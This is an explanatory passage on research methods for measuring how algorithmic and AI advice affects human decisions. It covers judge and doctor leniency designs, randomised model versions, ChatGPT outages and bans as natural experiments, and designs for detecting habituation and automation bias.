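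*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a manual for the method, gives a rule of thumb for how much of the naive comparison's bias remains. The remaining share is roughly one divided by the expected F statistic, which measures how much doctors' admission rates differ relative to chance variation. An F of 5 would leave about a fifth of the bias.

The obvious remedy is leave-one-out leniency, which calculates the doctor's admission rate from the other nine patients. This works if patients are assigned randomly across the whole study. Usually they are assigned randomly only within a department and a period, so researchers have to compare each doctor with the department's average. If the department has 40 patients and its average still includes the patient in question, admitting that patient raises the average by 2.5 points. The doctor then looks 2.5 points stricter by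 comparison, which biases the measure in the opposite direction from before.

The manual recommends the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE, which Kolesár studied in 2013. ("Jackknife" is the statistical term for leaving out one observation at a time.) For each patient, UJIVE estimates every doctor's leniency from the other patients only. It then subtracts the department's average from the assigned doctor's leniency, using those same estimates for both, so the patient's own admission affects neither figure. The result is the doctor's relative leniency, and the estimate is

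effect of admission = sum of (outcome × relative leniency) ÷ sum of (decision × relative leniency),

where both sums run over all patients. With only doctors A and B and very many patients, this gives the same −5 points as before.

The choice of estimator can affect results substantially. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed 32,514 startups' first patent applications to see whether winning a patent leads to more innovation. They used the assigned examiner as the instrument. The older method, which uses all the examiners as instruments without leaving out any application, gave estimates between those from the naive comparison and UJIVE. Its standard errors were a quarter to a third as large as UJIVE's, which made a biased estimate look precise. Winning a patent still increased later innovation under UJIVE.

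The same arithmetic can describe the patients on whom doctors differ. If 12% of A's patients are both over 65 and admitted, against 9% of B's, then (12 − 9) ÷ 10 = 30% of the patients on whom they differ are over 65. If B's figure were 13%, the answer would be −10%. A negative share is impossible, so unless the result is sampling error, one of the assumptions must have failed, though the calculation can't identify which. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests, but these can't identify the failed assumption either, because they test random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity jointly.

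### Judging the decisions that override an algorithm

A judge who overrides an algorithm may be using information the algorithm lacks, or may be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between judges to find out which is more common. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention for those with the highest risk of a new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode it in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

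Some overrides reflect only a preference for releasing more or fewer people. To remove the effect of this preference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare those defendants with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. If the judge's group misses court or gets arrested more often than the lowest-risk group would if released, the judge is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

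The difficulty is that judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The study fills this gap in three steps:

1. Take only defendants with scores low enough for the algorithm to release them. Because assignment to judges was close to random within each shift and period, every judge's share of this group should have about the same underlying risk.
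2. For each judge, plot the share of the group released against the rate of misconduct among those released. Draw a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates what misconduct would have been if the whole group had gone free.
3. Repeat this for other score cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate found among the judges.

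The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of all defendants, and for that group the line reached 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16% would therefore have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

Misconduct averaged 2.4 points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates. After allowing for sampling error, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges (standard error 6.1 points) do worse than the algorithm when they override it and 10% do better. Their 2025 published version reports the same split.

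The 90% figure is robust. Without the differences between judges, the missing outcomes would allow any figure from 0% to 98%. The main worry is that the extended line may not stay straight beyond the data. But when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The method also doesn't require monotonicity, which would be hard to defend here because it rules out the quite different misconduct rates found among judges with the same release rate.

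The claim that 69% of judges do worse than releasing people at random is more striking but less secure. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14.1 points and depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Among the 83% whom judges released, the rate was 15.9%. Together these figures imply a rate of about 9% among detained defendants, which would mean that judges detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. That is possible, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, and if the true figure were two points higher, the implied rate among detained defendants would be about 20%.

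The result can be consistent with the Dane County trial, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found no evidence favouring the tool alone over the judge. They evaluated that tool at its own threshold, which called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the algorithm ranks defendants, and an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them.

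All the judges in the study saw the algorithm's recommendation, and the 90% figure comes from comparing their decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. It therefore does not measure the effect of the advice. A judge who did worse than the algorithm might have done even worse without the recommendation.

The comparison is fair only if the judges and the algorithm have the same goal. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. In Virginia, judges were lenient with young offenders partly for reasons other than risk, so the method would have counted that leniency as a mistake.

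The better judges did not override the algorithm noticeably less often than the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

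Judges' performance persisted somewhat. Judges predicted from the first half of the data to do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse in the second half (standard error 0.27). But most judges' individual estimates were too noisy to identify the 10% reliably, so a court could not simply use them to decide which judges may override the algorithm.

### From changed decisions to changed outcomes

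Trials of advisory systems can often measure a change in decisions but are too small to measure its effect on health. A leniency design can supply the missing step. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a tool raises admissions by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 24%, and the comparison of doctors A and B shows that admission lowers deaths by 5 points. Chaining the two estimates gives

0.04 × (−5) = −0.2 percentage points.

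In 1,000 patients, the tool causes 40 extra admissions, which prevent 2 deaths. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,700 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the change in admissions. To detect the fall in deaths from 4.5% to 4.3%, it would need over 160,000 per arm. The same approach could combine Albright's estimate of how recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky with a leniency estimate of how bail affects later offending.

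The multiplication is valid only if the tool changes decisions for the same kind of patient as a switch from doctor B to doctor A does. The 5 points come from borderline patients, on whom two competent doctors disagree. A tool might prevent far more deaths per admission if it spots heart attacks both doctors would miss, or none if it mostly leads doctors to admit anxious but healthy people. If the calculation used Coussens and Ly's results, any tool that raised admissions for chest pain would appear to save nobody, even though a good tool would presumably select the extra patients better than a generally cautious doctor does.

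A net change of 4 points can also hide movement in both directions. Suppose the tool causes doctors to admit 10% of patients whom they would have sent home, and to send home 6% whom they would have admitted. If admission lowers the risk of death by 1 point in the first group and 5 points in the second, the change in the death rate is

−(0.10 × 1) + (0.06 × 5) = +0.2 percentage points.

The chained estimate predicted 2 lives saved per 1,000 patients, and the tool costs 2 instead.

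Researchers can partly check whether the two groups of patients are alike. The calculation that gave the share of over-65s among the patients doctors disagree about also works in the trial, with access to the tool as the instrument. If 30% of the patients doctors disagree about are over 65 but 70% of the tool's extra admissions are, the chain is unreliable. If the groups match on age, symptoms and test results, the chain is more believable, though the groups could still differ in ways the records don't show.

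The advice must also affect survival only through admission. An alert that leads a doctor to admit a patient may also lead the hospital to start antibiotics sooner, and chaining would miss that benefit.

### Using readiness to follow advice as an instrument

Professionals also differ in how readily they follow advice. If patients are randomly assigned to clinicians, a researcher might use this readiness as an instrument for following the advice. Suppose clinician C's decisions match a tool's advice in 80% of visits and clinician D's in 60%, and 90% of C's patients recover, compared with 88% of D's. Dividing the 2-point difference in recovery by the 0.20 difference in matching gives 10, so following the advice would appear to raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

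Exclusion is hard to believe here, because readiness to follow advice may be related to skill. D might ignore the tool because D is an excellent diagnostician who rarely needs it. If D's skill would have made D's patients recover 1 point more often than C's under the same decisions about the advice, following the advice raises recovery by (2 + 1) ÷ 0.20 = 15 points. Or C might follow the tool because C is conscientious about everything, including washing hands and calling patients back. If that conscientiousness alone raises recovery by 3 points, following the advice lowers it by 5 points. Random assignment of patients doesn't help, because the problem lies in differences between the clinicians.

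The evidence is mixed on whether decision-makers' skill is related to how readily they override advice. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed. They also cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. Researchers can't assume there is no relationship in a new setting, and a test would often fail to detect one in a study with only a few dozen professionals.

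Measuring readiness also requires some visits in shadow mode, because C's 80% is an agreement rate and doesn't separate readiness from ordinary agreement.

Those visits also offer a partial solution. If chance decides in which visits each clinician sees the advice, researchers can compare every clinician with themselves. Suppose seeing the advice raises C's matches by 10 points and recovery by 1.0 point, and raises D's matches by 2 points and recovery by 0.2 points. The extra 8 points of matching go with an extra 0.8 points of recovery, which again implies that following the advice raises recovery by 10 points. This comparison removes differences in skill that affect recovery equally with or without the tool, but not differences in how well C and D choose which advice to follow. If D follows only the best 2% of the suggestions while C accepts good and bad alike, comparing them won't show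 how recovery would change if D followed more of the advice.

### Model versions in place of doctors

An AI company that randomly assigns users to different versions of a model has something like a leniency design, with versions in place of doctors. Here the design can estimate the advice effect itself, because the version changes the advice and the outcome is the user's decision.

Suppose version 1 advises users to see a doctor in 30% of conversations about symptoms and version 2 does so in 20%. Within a week, 14% of version 1's users and 12% of version 2's users have seen a doctor. Dividing the 2-point difference in visits by the 10-point difference in advice gives 0.2, which suggests that the advice raises the chance of a visit by 20 percentage points among users whom the two versions would advise differently.

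Random routing makes the users of each version comparable, but the versions differ in much besides whether they recommend a doctor. Version 1 may write longer answers, mention frightening diseases more often or explain home treatment badly. If such differences account for 1 of the 2 points, the effect of advising people to see a doctor is only 10 points. A company choosing between the versions can use the 2-point difference without the exclusion assumption, which is needed only to attribute the difference to one piece of advice.

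Versions do have an advantage over doctors, since a researcher can run both on the same question. The researcher can then check monotonicity directly by counting how often version 2 recommends a doctor when version 1 does not. They can also test exclusion among users who would get the same recommendation from both versions. If 10% of version 1's users in that group see a doctor and 9% of version 2's do, and the difference isn't sampling error, something other than the recommendation must be affecting them.

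Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, applied this idea to admissions at a selective US university, where the exclusion assumption is much easier to defend. They trained two similar models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. The officers didn't know which model had produced the score, and the display was otherwise identical, so the choice of model could affect them only through the score.

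The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically significant. When both models gave the same score, admission rates did not differ significantly by which model was used. This is consistent with the exclusion assumption that the choice of model affects admission only through the score shown.

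Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score, apparently mostly because officers and models favoured the same applicants. That pattern alone could therefore lead someone to overestimate how much officers relied on the scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on decisions, but the data are consistent with a larger effect. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so 0.42 percentage points is a relative increase of roughly a tenth, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about a quarter. The change in advice was also often small. When the models disagreed, their scores were only one step apart in 45% of cases, and many applicants had little chance with either score. The experiment had no group without a score, so it can't show how seeing any score affected decisions.

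A chatbot's advice is harder to isolate than a number on a form. The two versions' first replies may lead users to ask different follow-up questions, and the conversations are then no longer comparable. Researchers can avoid this by classifying only the advice in the first reply, but this ignores whatever changed the user's mind later. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time, so running the other version afterwards may not reproduce the advice that user would have seen.

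## Outages, bans and other sudden losses of access

When an advisory system fails, all its users lose its advice at once. If their decisions then change, and the failure had nothing to do with those decisions, the advice must have been influencing them. Suppose clinicians refer 24% of patients while the referral tool works and 21% during a six-hour server fault. If the patients in those hours were like the patients at the same hours on other days, the tool was raising the referral rate by 3 percentage points. The hospital can also run the tool on those visits afterwards and count how often the clinicians' decisions matched the advice they never saw.

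Public chatbots have outages too, but researchers outside the companies that run them don't know who would have asked for advice or what the answer would have been. So they have looked for the effects of outages in decisions that others record, mostly stock trades.

### The regression on trading data

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages of ChatGPT that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted 101 minutes on average. The study covers retail investors, who are private individuals trading their own money, and identifies their trades by the fraction-of-a-cent price improvement that brokers often give them.

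On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 and was still down when the market closed at 16:00. That gives 40 five-minute intervals. The comparison is the same 40 intervals on the five previous trading days, except 15 March, which had an outage of its own. For each stock in each interval, the regression is

trades = β × outage + firm effect + interval effect + controls + error,

where "outage" is 1 during an outage and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some stocks always trading more than others. The interval effect ensures that 12:45 on 20 March is compared only with 12:45 on its own comparison days. The controls include recent returns, company size and the number of analysts who follow the stock.

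The estimate of β was −4.1 retail trades, a fall of 6.3% relative to the average of 65.2 (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 11%). The number of shares traded fell by 5.6%.

Like other intention-to-treat effects, these figures are diluted by people who don't use the system, and the trading data don't show how many do. If people who would have consulted ChatGPT at that moment made a fifth of the trades, they cut their trading by about a third, or by about a sixth if they made two-fifths.

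### Quiet days and placebo tests

The regression removes differences between stocks and between times of day, but it can't remove differences between days. Every observation from an outage day falls within the outage, so adjusting for the day would also remove the outage's effect. If the outages fell on quiet days, β would be negative even if no investor used ChatGPT. The 1.6 million observations do little to reduce this risk because they come from only 21 outages.

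A placebo test runs the same regression where there should be no effect. Xiaoxue He moved the outage label to the day before each outage and got t-statistics of −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. The placebo estimates are not significant, but they are negative, so trading may already have been a little slow before the outages. A more demanding test would draw thousands of random sets of 21 windows without outages and count how often trades fell by 6%.

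There is a serious possibility that the outages happened to fall on quiet days in the market. The part of volatility that comes from the whole market moving together was 27.5% lower during outages. It is hard to see how losing a chatbot could calm the entire market that much when retail trades fell by only 6%, even if some professionals were using it too. The study found fewer trades, smaller price swings and less movement in common, which is what one would expect on quiet days.

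Other explanations look less likely. The fall in trades remained after excluding days with company news, four outages that coincided with major economic announcements, and outages shorter than 30 minutes. OpenAI reported causes for 11 of the 21 outages, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none of these causes had an obvious connection with the stock market.

Comparisons with nearby days can produce large false effects. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers and used those at Anthropic and OpenAI to study activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Automated programs there force the sale of borrowers' collateral when its price drops too far. These sales were 75% lower during outages than at the same hours on nearby days, although other automated trading continued at its usual pace. In one version of the comparison,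 sales were also low in two of the three periods before the outages began. Wu does not explain the gap, but forced sales come in bursts when prices fall, so a few bursts on the comparison days could have created it.

### Fresh news and price impact

Comparing companies on the same day is a better way to separate the effect of an outage from that of a quiet market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had released news immediately before or during them. Suppose volume fell by 12% for companies with news and by 5% for the rest. A quiet market could explain the 7-point gap only if it affected companies with news more. The larger fall for these companies is also consistent with investors using ChatGPT to understand announcements.

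The study covers eight outages between February and August 2023. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the research was done, give different figures for the overall fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives about 10%, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives about 6%. Chong adds that the marked decline came only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research and not to place orders. The decline was larger among institutions than among retail investors.

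In both outage studies, price impact, the amount by which a trade moves the price, was also lower during outages, by 15% in Xiaoxue He's data. Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute this to a fall in informed trading, since trades by people who know something move prices more. On this reading, ChatGPT makes prices more accurate. Xiaoxue He argues instead that ChatGPT draws retail investors towards the same signals and away from trading against recent price moves, a practice that normally steadies the market.

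Later price changes could help to distinguish informed trading from overreaction, because informed trading should move a price permanently, while an overreaction should reverse. Xiaoxue He found that prices fell after heavy retail selling at normal times and recovered within days, and that this recovery was weaker after selling during outages. That fits overreaction, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (it was clearer for selling that earlier trades and returns did not predict). If ChatGPT caused the overreaction, reversals should also have been weaker after buying during outages, but the results for buying point the other way. In figures presented in June 2026, buying during outages was followed by a reversal within three days, and the difference from normal times was significant.

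*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that prices took longer to absorb information during outages, which supports Cheng, Lin and Zhao. The case that ChatGPT made prices worse is weaker than the case that it improved them, though neither study observed what people asked ChatGPT or what it told them.

### Herding among investors who use the same model

If 10,000 investors independently misjudge a share's value by about $1 each, the average of their estimates will be off by about one cent, but it will be off by $1 if they all take the same $1 error from one model. Regulators worry about this kind of herding, in which people act alike because they share a source rather than because they copy each other. Qiang Cheng told Lee that if nearly everyone traded on one tool's recommendations, there would "only be one voice in the market".

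Some evidence suggests that retail investors trade in line with ChatGPT. Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that used AI to score the sentiment of information about companies and checked whether investors traded in the same direction. Retail trades began to align with the AI's scores almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the alignment weakened during outages. This comes close to measuring the advice effect as a change in agreement, with the AI score as a proxy for advice the researchers could not see.

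If investors follow the same advice, their orders should be more one-sided, with most buying a stock or most selling it. Xiaoxue He found no significant change in one-sidedness during ChatGPT outages. The balance between buying and selling varied more from one interval to the next, which Xiaoxue He interprets as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates investors. But the balance also varies more by chance when there are fewer trades. If purchases and sales are equally likely, the balance (purchases minus sales, divided by all trades) has a standard deviation of 1/√n for n trades, which is 0.124 for 65 trades and 0.128 for 61. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the estimated 0.006 increase in variability.

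Stocks also moved together less during outages. Within industries, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the variation in returns, compared with 20.8% at other times. This could reflect less herding, but quiet days would also show a drop like this.

Using different models can also lead investors to disagree. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave the same headlines to six models. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news as good for the next day's share price and two rated it as bad. Stocks on which the models' ratings differed more had lower returns over the following week, and this relationship was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages. One explanation is that investors were adopting the conflicting ratings of the models they used. Users of one model can therefore herd together while disagreement across the market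 grows, and the balance between the two depends on how many people use each model.

### Italy's ban

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to the company's handling of personal data. It restored the service on 28 April. Most people can't put off a decision for four weeks, so the ban could in principle reveal more about how AI advice changes decisions than a two-hour outage could.

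Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during Italy's ban. The comparison is good because both groups were following the same company news, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts themselves changed.

The study's better-known result is that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT lost about 9% of their market value relative to less exposed ones. This result is harder to interpret because share prices reflect expectations about many years, and the ban was also news about how Italy might regulate AI. The losses did not noticeably reverse in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so they probably reflect more than the loss of ChatGPT for four weeks.

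Many Italians kept their access to ChatGPT during Italy's ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped by 52.2 percentage points on the first Monday of the ban. Programmers' output dipped but recovered quickly. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that such workarounds make the estimated effect of losing access too small.

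The ban was also a single event in one country, so anything else that happened in Italy that April could have affected the results, just as Australia's referendum could have in the Change.org study. Evidence on market quality is also inconsistent. The gap between buying and selling prices widened in Italy during the ban but narrowed during outages in the United States, according to both Xiaoxue He and the 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao.

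The ban gives some evidence about the quality of investors' decisions. Xiaoxue He cites a 2025 study by Even-Tov and colleagues in which investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban, with no change in abnormal returns. They were taking more risk for no extra return, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them diversify. The American outage studies don't follow individual accounts, so they can't test this in the same way, and some of the trades that disappeared may have been bad ones.

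### Waiting and switching

During an outage, an investor who wants ChatGPT's opinion may wait an hour and then make the same trade. This lowers the number of trades during the outage and raises it afterward, although the decision hasn't changed. Researchers can check for such delays by continuing to count trades after the service returns.

Wu did so for people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum. AI was helping them to write code and not advising them on trades, but the timing is informative. After an eight-hour outage, the number of people releasing a new trading program changed as follows:

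| Day | Change from the usual rate |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | −33% |
| One day later | −18% |
| Two days later | −34% |
| Three days later | +23% |
| All four days together | −15% |

The rebound suggests that programmers postponed some releases, though the rebound alone is not statistically significant. The loss over the four days was about 60% of one day's usual releases. Counting only the day of the outage would have missed nearly half of that loss, and stopping just before the rebound would have overstated it. The same people's releases of all kinds of program, more than nine-tenths of which were unrelated to trading, hardly changed. This is a useful placebo because a general lull would have reduced those releases too.

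The size of an effect should also be plausible given the time lost. An early draft of *Generative AI and Asset Management* reported that the benefit hedge funds got from ChatGPT was 64% smaller in quarters with many outages. There were only two such quarters, and just 13 outages in the 15 months of data lasted more than an hour. Losing a few hours of access could hardly remove most of a quarter's benefit. The draft suggests that frequent failures may also have made managers trust the tool less, but with only two quarters, almost anything else could be responsible. The abstract and introduction of the August 2025 version, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, don't mention the test.

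Some outages happen because too many people are using the system. In Wu's registry, overload accounts for 19% of the AI outages with a stated cause, though providers usually don't state one. If a market shock sends investors to ChatGPT and overloads it, the outage will coincide with heavy trading. Suppose there are 65 trades per interval on an ordinary day, and the shock would have raised that to 70 with ChatGPT working, but the outage cuts it to 66. Compared with an ordinary day, the outage appears to have increased trading by 1, when it reduced trading by 4.

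Users can also switch to another provider during an outage, which then measures their reliance on one company's model, not on AI in general. ChatGPT had few close rivals in early 2023, but investors now have many alternatives. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March 2023 and November 2025 and separates severe failures of one provider from failures of several at once. If people switch, the way stock prices react to news should change more when several providers fail together than when only one does.

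### Why losing access differs from gaining it

Even a perfectly measured outage effect need not equal what people gained when they first got the system, because using it may have changed them. Suppose a support agent's record looks like this:

| Situation | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Before getting the tool | 2.0 |
| After six months with the tool | 2.3 |
| During an outage, if the agent has learned from the tool | 2.2 |
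| During an outage, if the agent has lost practice | 1.8 |

Suppose a tool raises an agent's output by 0.3. An outage would put its effect at 0.1 if the agent had learned from the tool, and at 0.5 if the agent had lost skill while using it. Among the support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, learning seems to have mattered more than loss of skill. Wu notes that agents who had used the assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. An outage study would therefore have found almost no effect, even though the tool had made them 15% more productive.

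## Effects that change with use and spread to other decisions

The result of a trial can also depend on how long it lasts, because people may learn from the system, lose practice by relying on it, or tire of its advice and stop reading it.

A single average can hide an effect that changes with use. Suppose a referral tool raises the share of correct decisions by 4 percentage points in its first month, and the effect then falls steadily to −3 points in the sixth. The six-month average is +0.5 points, so the tool would seem to make almost no difference, although it helped at first and did harm by the end.

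### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these changes. Each one compares people at the same date who have had different access to the tool. In the referral example, suppose the clinicians' results in month 6 are as follows:

| Access to the tool | Correct decisions in month 6 |
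|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in month 6 | 84% |
| Since month 1 | 77% |
| Since month 1, but removed in month 6 | 75% |

- The *global effect* compares having the tool throughout with never having it: 77 − 80 = −3 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares getting it for the first time with never having it: 84 − 80 = +4 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares having it throughout with getting it for the first time: 77 − 84 = −7 points.
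- The *skilling effect* compares losing it after long use with never having it: 75 − 80 = −5 points. A negative figure means that people have lost skill, and a positive one that they have gained it.

The first three are linked:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect,

or −3 = 4 − 7. A short trial with new users would find a gain of 4 points and recommend a tool that makes regular users worse.

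A tool can also make decisions worse at first, because it confuses people, and then improve them once people know it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that users of such a tool should practise on realistic cases before using it for real decisions.

A negative habituation effect may mean that clinicians rely on the tool too much or that they have begun to ignore it. Counting the decisions they change to match the tool helps to tell which. Suppose that, in 1,000 visits, new users change 100 decisions to match the tool, and the tool is right in 70 and wrong in 30, a net gain of 40 correct decisions, or 4 percentage points. In the same number of visits, regular users change 300, and the tool is right in 135 and wrong in 165, a net loss of 30. The regular users are accepting too much of the advice. If they had stopped reading it, the global effect would have shrunk towards zero, but it would have become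 negative only if they had also lost skill.

### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The physicians' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the model corrected more errors than it caused.

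If automation bias grows with use, a trial that randomises cases will measure the wrong amount of it. Wang and Baiocchi show this with a simple model. When clinicians see the advice, the chance that their decision matches it rises by

*a* + *b* × *S*,

where *S* is a weighted average of how often they saw advice in earlier cases, from 0 for never to 1 for always. Suppose *a* is 5 points and *b* is 20. If every case comes with advice, *S* approaches 1 and matching rises by 25 points. In a trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, *S* settles around one half and matching rises by only 15.

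If the tool is right 80% of the time, each extra point of matching adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of correct decisions. The trial therefore reports a gain of 9 points, when full use would bring 15. For a long trial that shows advice in a share *p* of cases, with a tool that is right in a share *r*, the general formula is

error in the estimate = −(1 − *p*) × (2*r* − 1) × *b*.

Showing the advice in 90% of cases would cut the error from 6 points to 1.2, but few cases without advice would remain for comparison.

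This model is a poor guide to whether automation bias does harm because it assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Under that assumption, any tool that is right more than half the time does more good the more often people follow it. The 46 physicians instead adopted 64.3% of the right answers that would have corrected them and about 35% of the wrong answers that would have misled them.

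Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to a system that warns them too often or wrongly, produces the opposite error, so the trial overstates the benefit. Suppose advice at first raises the share of decisions that match it by 15 points. Seeing the tool's mistakes then cuts that increase by 10 points when every case comes with advice, as in full use, but by only 5 when half do, as in the trial. With the same 80% accuracy, the gain is 6 points in the trial and 3 in full use. In a third model, people gradually learn which advice to trust, and the trial understates the benefit because it gives them only half the practice.

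Raji and Liu make a related argument about judges, who want to treat similar defendants alike. A judge who sees risk scores in only some cases might ignore them for the sake of consistency. In the simplest version of their model, the judge follows every recommendation once the share of past cases with a score exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half of cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if all cases had a score.

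In two of their other models, judges become less responsive to the tool either as it labels more people high-risk, because courts can act on only so many warnings, or as they see it make more mistakes. The researchers' choice of a cut-off for "high risk" can therefore change the effect they are trying to measure. Imai and colleagues found no evidence of carry-over between hearings in Dane County but, as Wang and Baiocchi note, acknowledged that their test might have had too little power to detect it.

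### The stepped double wedge

Measuring all four effects requires people with each kind of access at the same date. A stepped-wedge trial staggers when people get the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge, which also staggers when people lose it. With three months, chance assigns each clinician to one of six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
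| Never | None | None | None |
| Start in month 2 | None | Tool | Tool |
| Start in month 3 | None | None | Tool |
| Stop in month 2 | Tool | None | None |
| Stop in month 3 | Tool | Tool | None |

In month 3, the difference between the "start in month 3" and "never" groups gives the immediate effect, and the difference between the "stop in month 3" and "never" groups gives the skilling effect.

The design needs many more people than an ordinary trial. With ten clinicians in each group, only 20 of the 60 contribute to the global effect in month 3, whereas an ordinary trial would compare 30 with 30. The standard error is therefore about 1.7 times as large, and matching the ordinary trial would take 180 clinicians. Longer trials need more groups and so cost more. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that limit the worst-case error. The largest is the "never" group, which three of the four comparisons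 use.

A small trial may estimate the average global effect more accurately by randomising cases, despite the bias this introduces. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the stepped double wedge was more accurate only with at least about 175 decision-makers when *b* was 20 points, and about 833 when *b* was 10 points. The median trial in their review of the field had 89 decision-makers. But a trial that randomises cases can't separate the four effects unless researchers assume a particular model of how people change.

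The design also requires the tool to stay the same throughout, which is unrealistic for a chatbot that its developer keeps updating and that adapts to each user.

Few researchers have tried to measure these changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which some people used the advice more than once. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after access ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool extracted the data and one researcher corrected it. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, which may be too few for habits to form.

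### Changes in alerts and in use

In the 2025 study of AI Consult in Nairobi, the share of visits in which the clinician's first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid problems before the tool flagged them.

That is plausible, but Penda was also adjusting the tool's instructions and alert thresholds during the first month to prevent alert fatigue, so red alerts could have fallen partly because the tool became more lenient. Comparing with the shadow-mode group helps separate the two explanations, because a change in thresholds would reduce alerts there too, while learning from the alerts mostly would not.

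Even a fall relative to that group would not be a skilling effect, because the clinicians still had the tool and knew it was reading their notes. Penda could have measured the skilling effect by switching some of them to shadow mode for the last few weeks and checking whether their first drafts stayed better.

Penda had good reason to worry about alert fatigue. In testing, when a clinician acknowledged one red alert, the software checked the next part of the notes, even if the clinician was still typing. This could set off a string of inappropriate pop-ups. Engineers fixed the fault before launch.

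People who can choose whether to open a tool may use it less over time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week emergency department trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, published in *Nature Medicine*. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each extra hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

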